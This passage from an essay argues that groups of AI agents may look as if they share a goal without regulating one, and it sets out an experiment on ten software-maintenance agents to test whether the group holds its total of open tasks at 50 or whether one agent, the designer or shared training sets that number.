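A frog's cells share a genome, and a very long history of selection has favoured cells that cooperate. They stick together, exchange signals and close wounds even in a new arrangement. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, make a similar point about the brain, which evolution and learning have made capable even though its neurons are unaware of its goals. AI components from different developers have no such shared history, so a random combination of them is less likely to regulate anything as a group.

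AI groups can easily look as if they share a goal. Their members may be copies of one model, have learned from the same texts, or follow the same instructions. A controlling program may assign their work. Any of these could make the members act alike without the group correcting departures from a goal.

Unlike skin cells, language models can state a goal in a sentence and pass it on. A group could adopt a goal very quickly this way, but it would be a goal that one member already had.

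### A test for a combined system

AI groups have one great advantage for experimenters, because they can copy an agent with its memory intact and run it alone under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a cell.

Suppose ten agents maintain a piece of software, each instructed only to look after its own list of tasks. Researchers suspect that the group keeps the total number of open tasks at 50. They should write this number down before deleting 20 tasks and, on another occasion, adding 20. If the total returns to 50 both times, they can block the usual way of getting back to 50, for instance by preventing agents from closing tasks, and see whether the agents do it by combining tasks or opening fewer new ones instead.

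Even if the agents do, each might only be keeping its own list at five. To find out, the researchers lock one agent's list at 15, which raises the total to 60. If each agent regulates only its own list, the total will stay at 60. If the group regulates the total, the other nine agents will cut their combined tasks from 45 to 35, even though each of their lists was already at five.

To test whether one agent accounts for the result, the researchers should next run each agent alone with the information it normally gets from the others. If one of them tries to bring the total to 50, the goal is that agent's. Removing agents one by one isn't enough, because the system could fail without an agent that doesn't have the goal, just as a thermostat stops working without its sensor.

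Finally, the researchers should look for the number 50, or anything that implies it, in the instructions and the controlling program. They can also reword the instructions and replace some agents with models from another developer. If the total then settles somewhere else, the original 50 probably came from the designer or from a habit common to copies of one model. If the total still returns to 50, shared training could be the reason, because models from different developers have often learned from many of the same texts.
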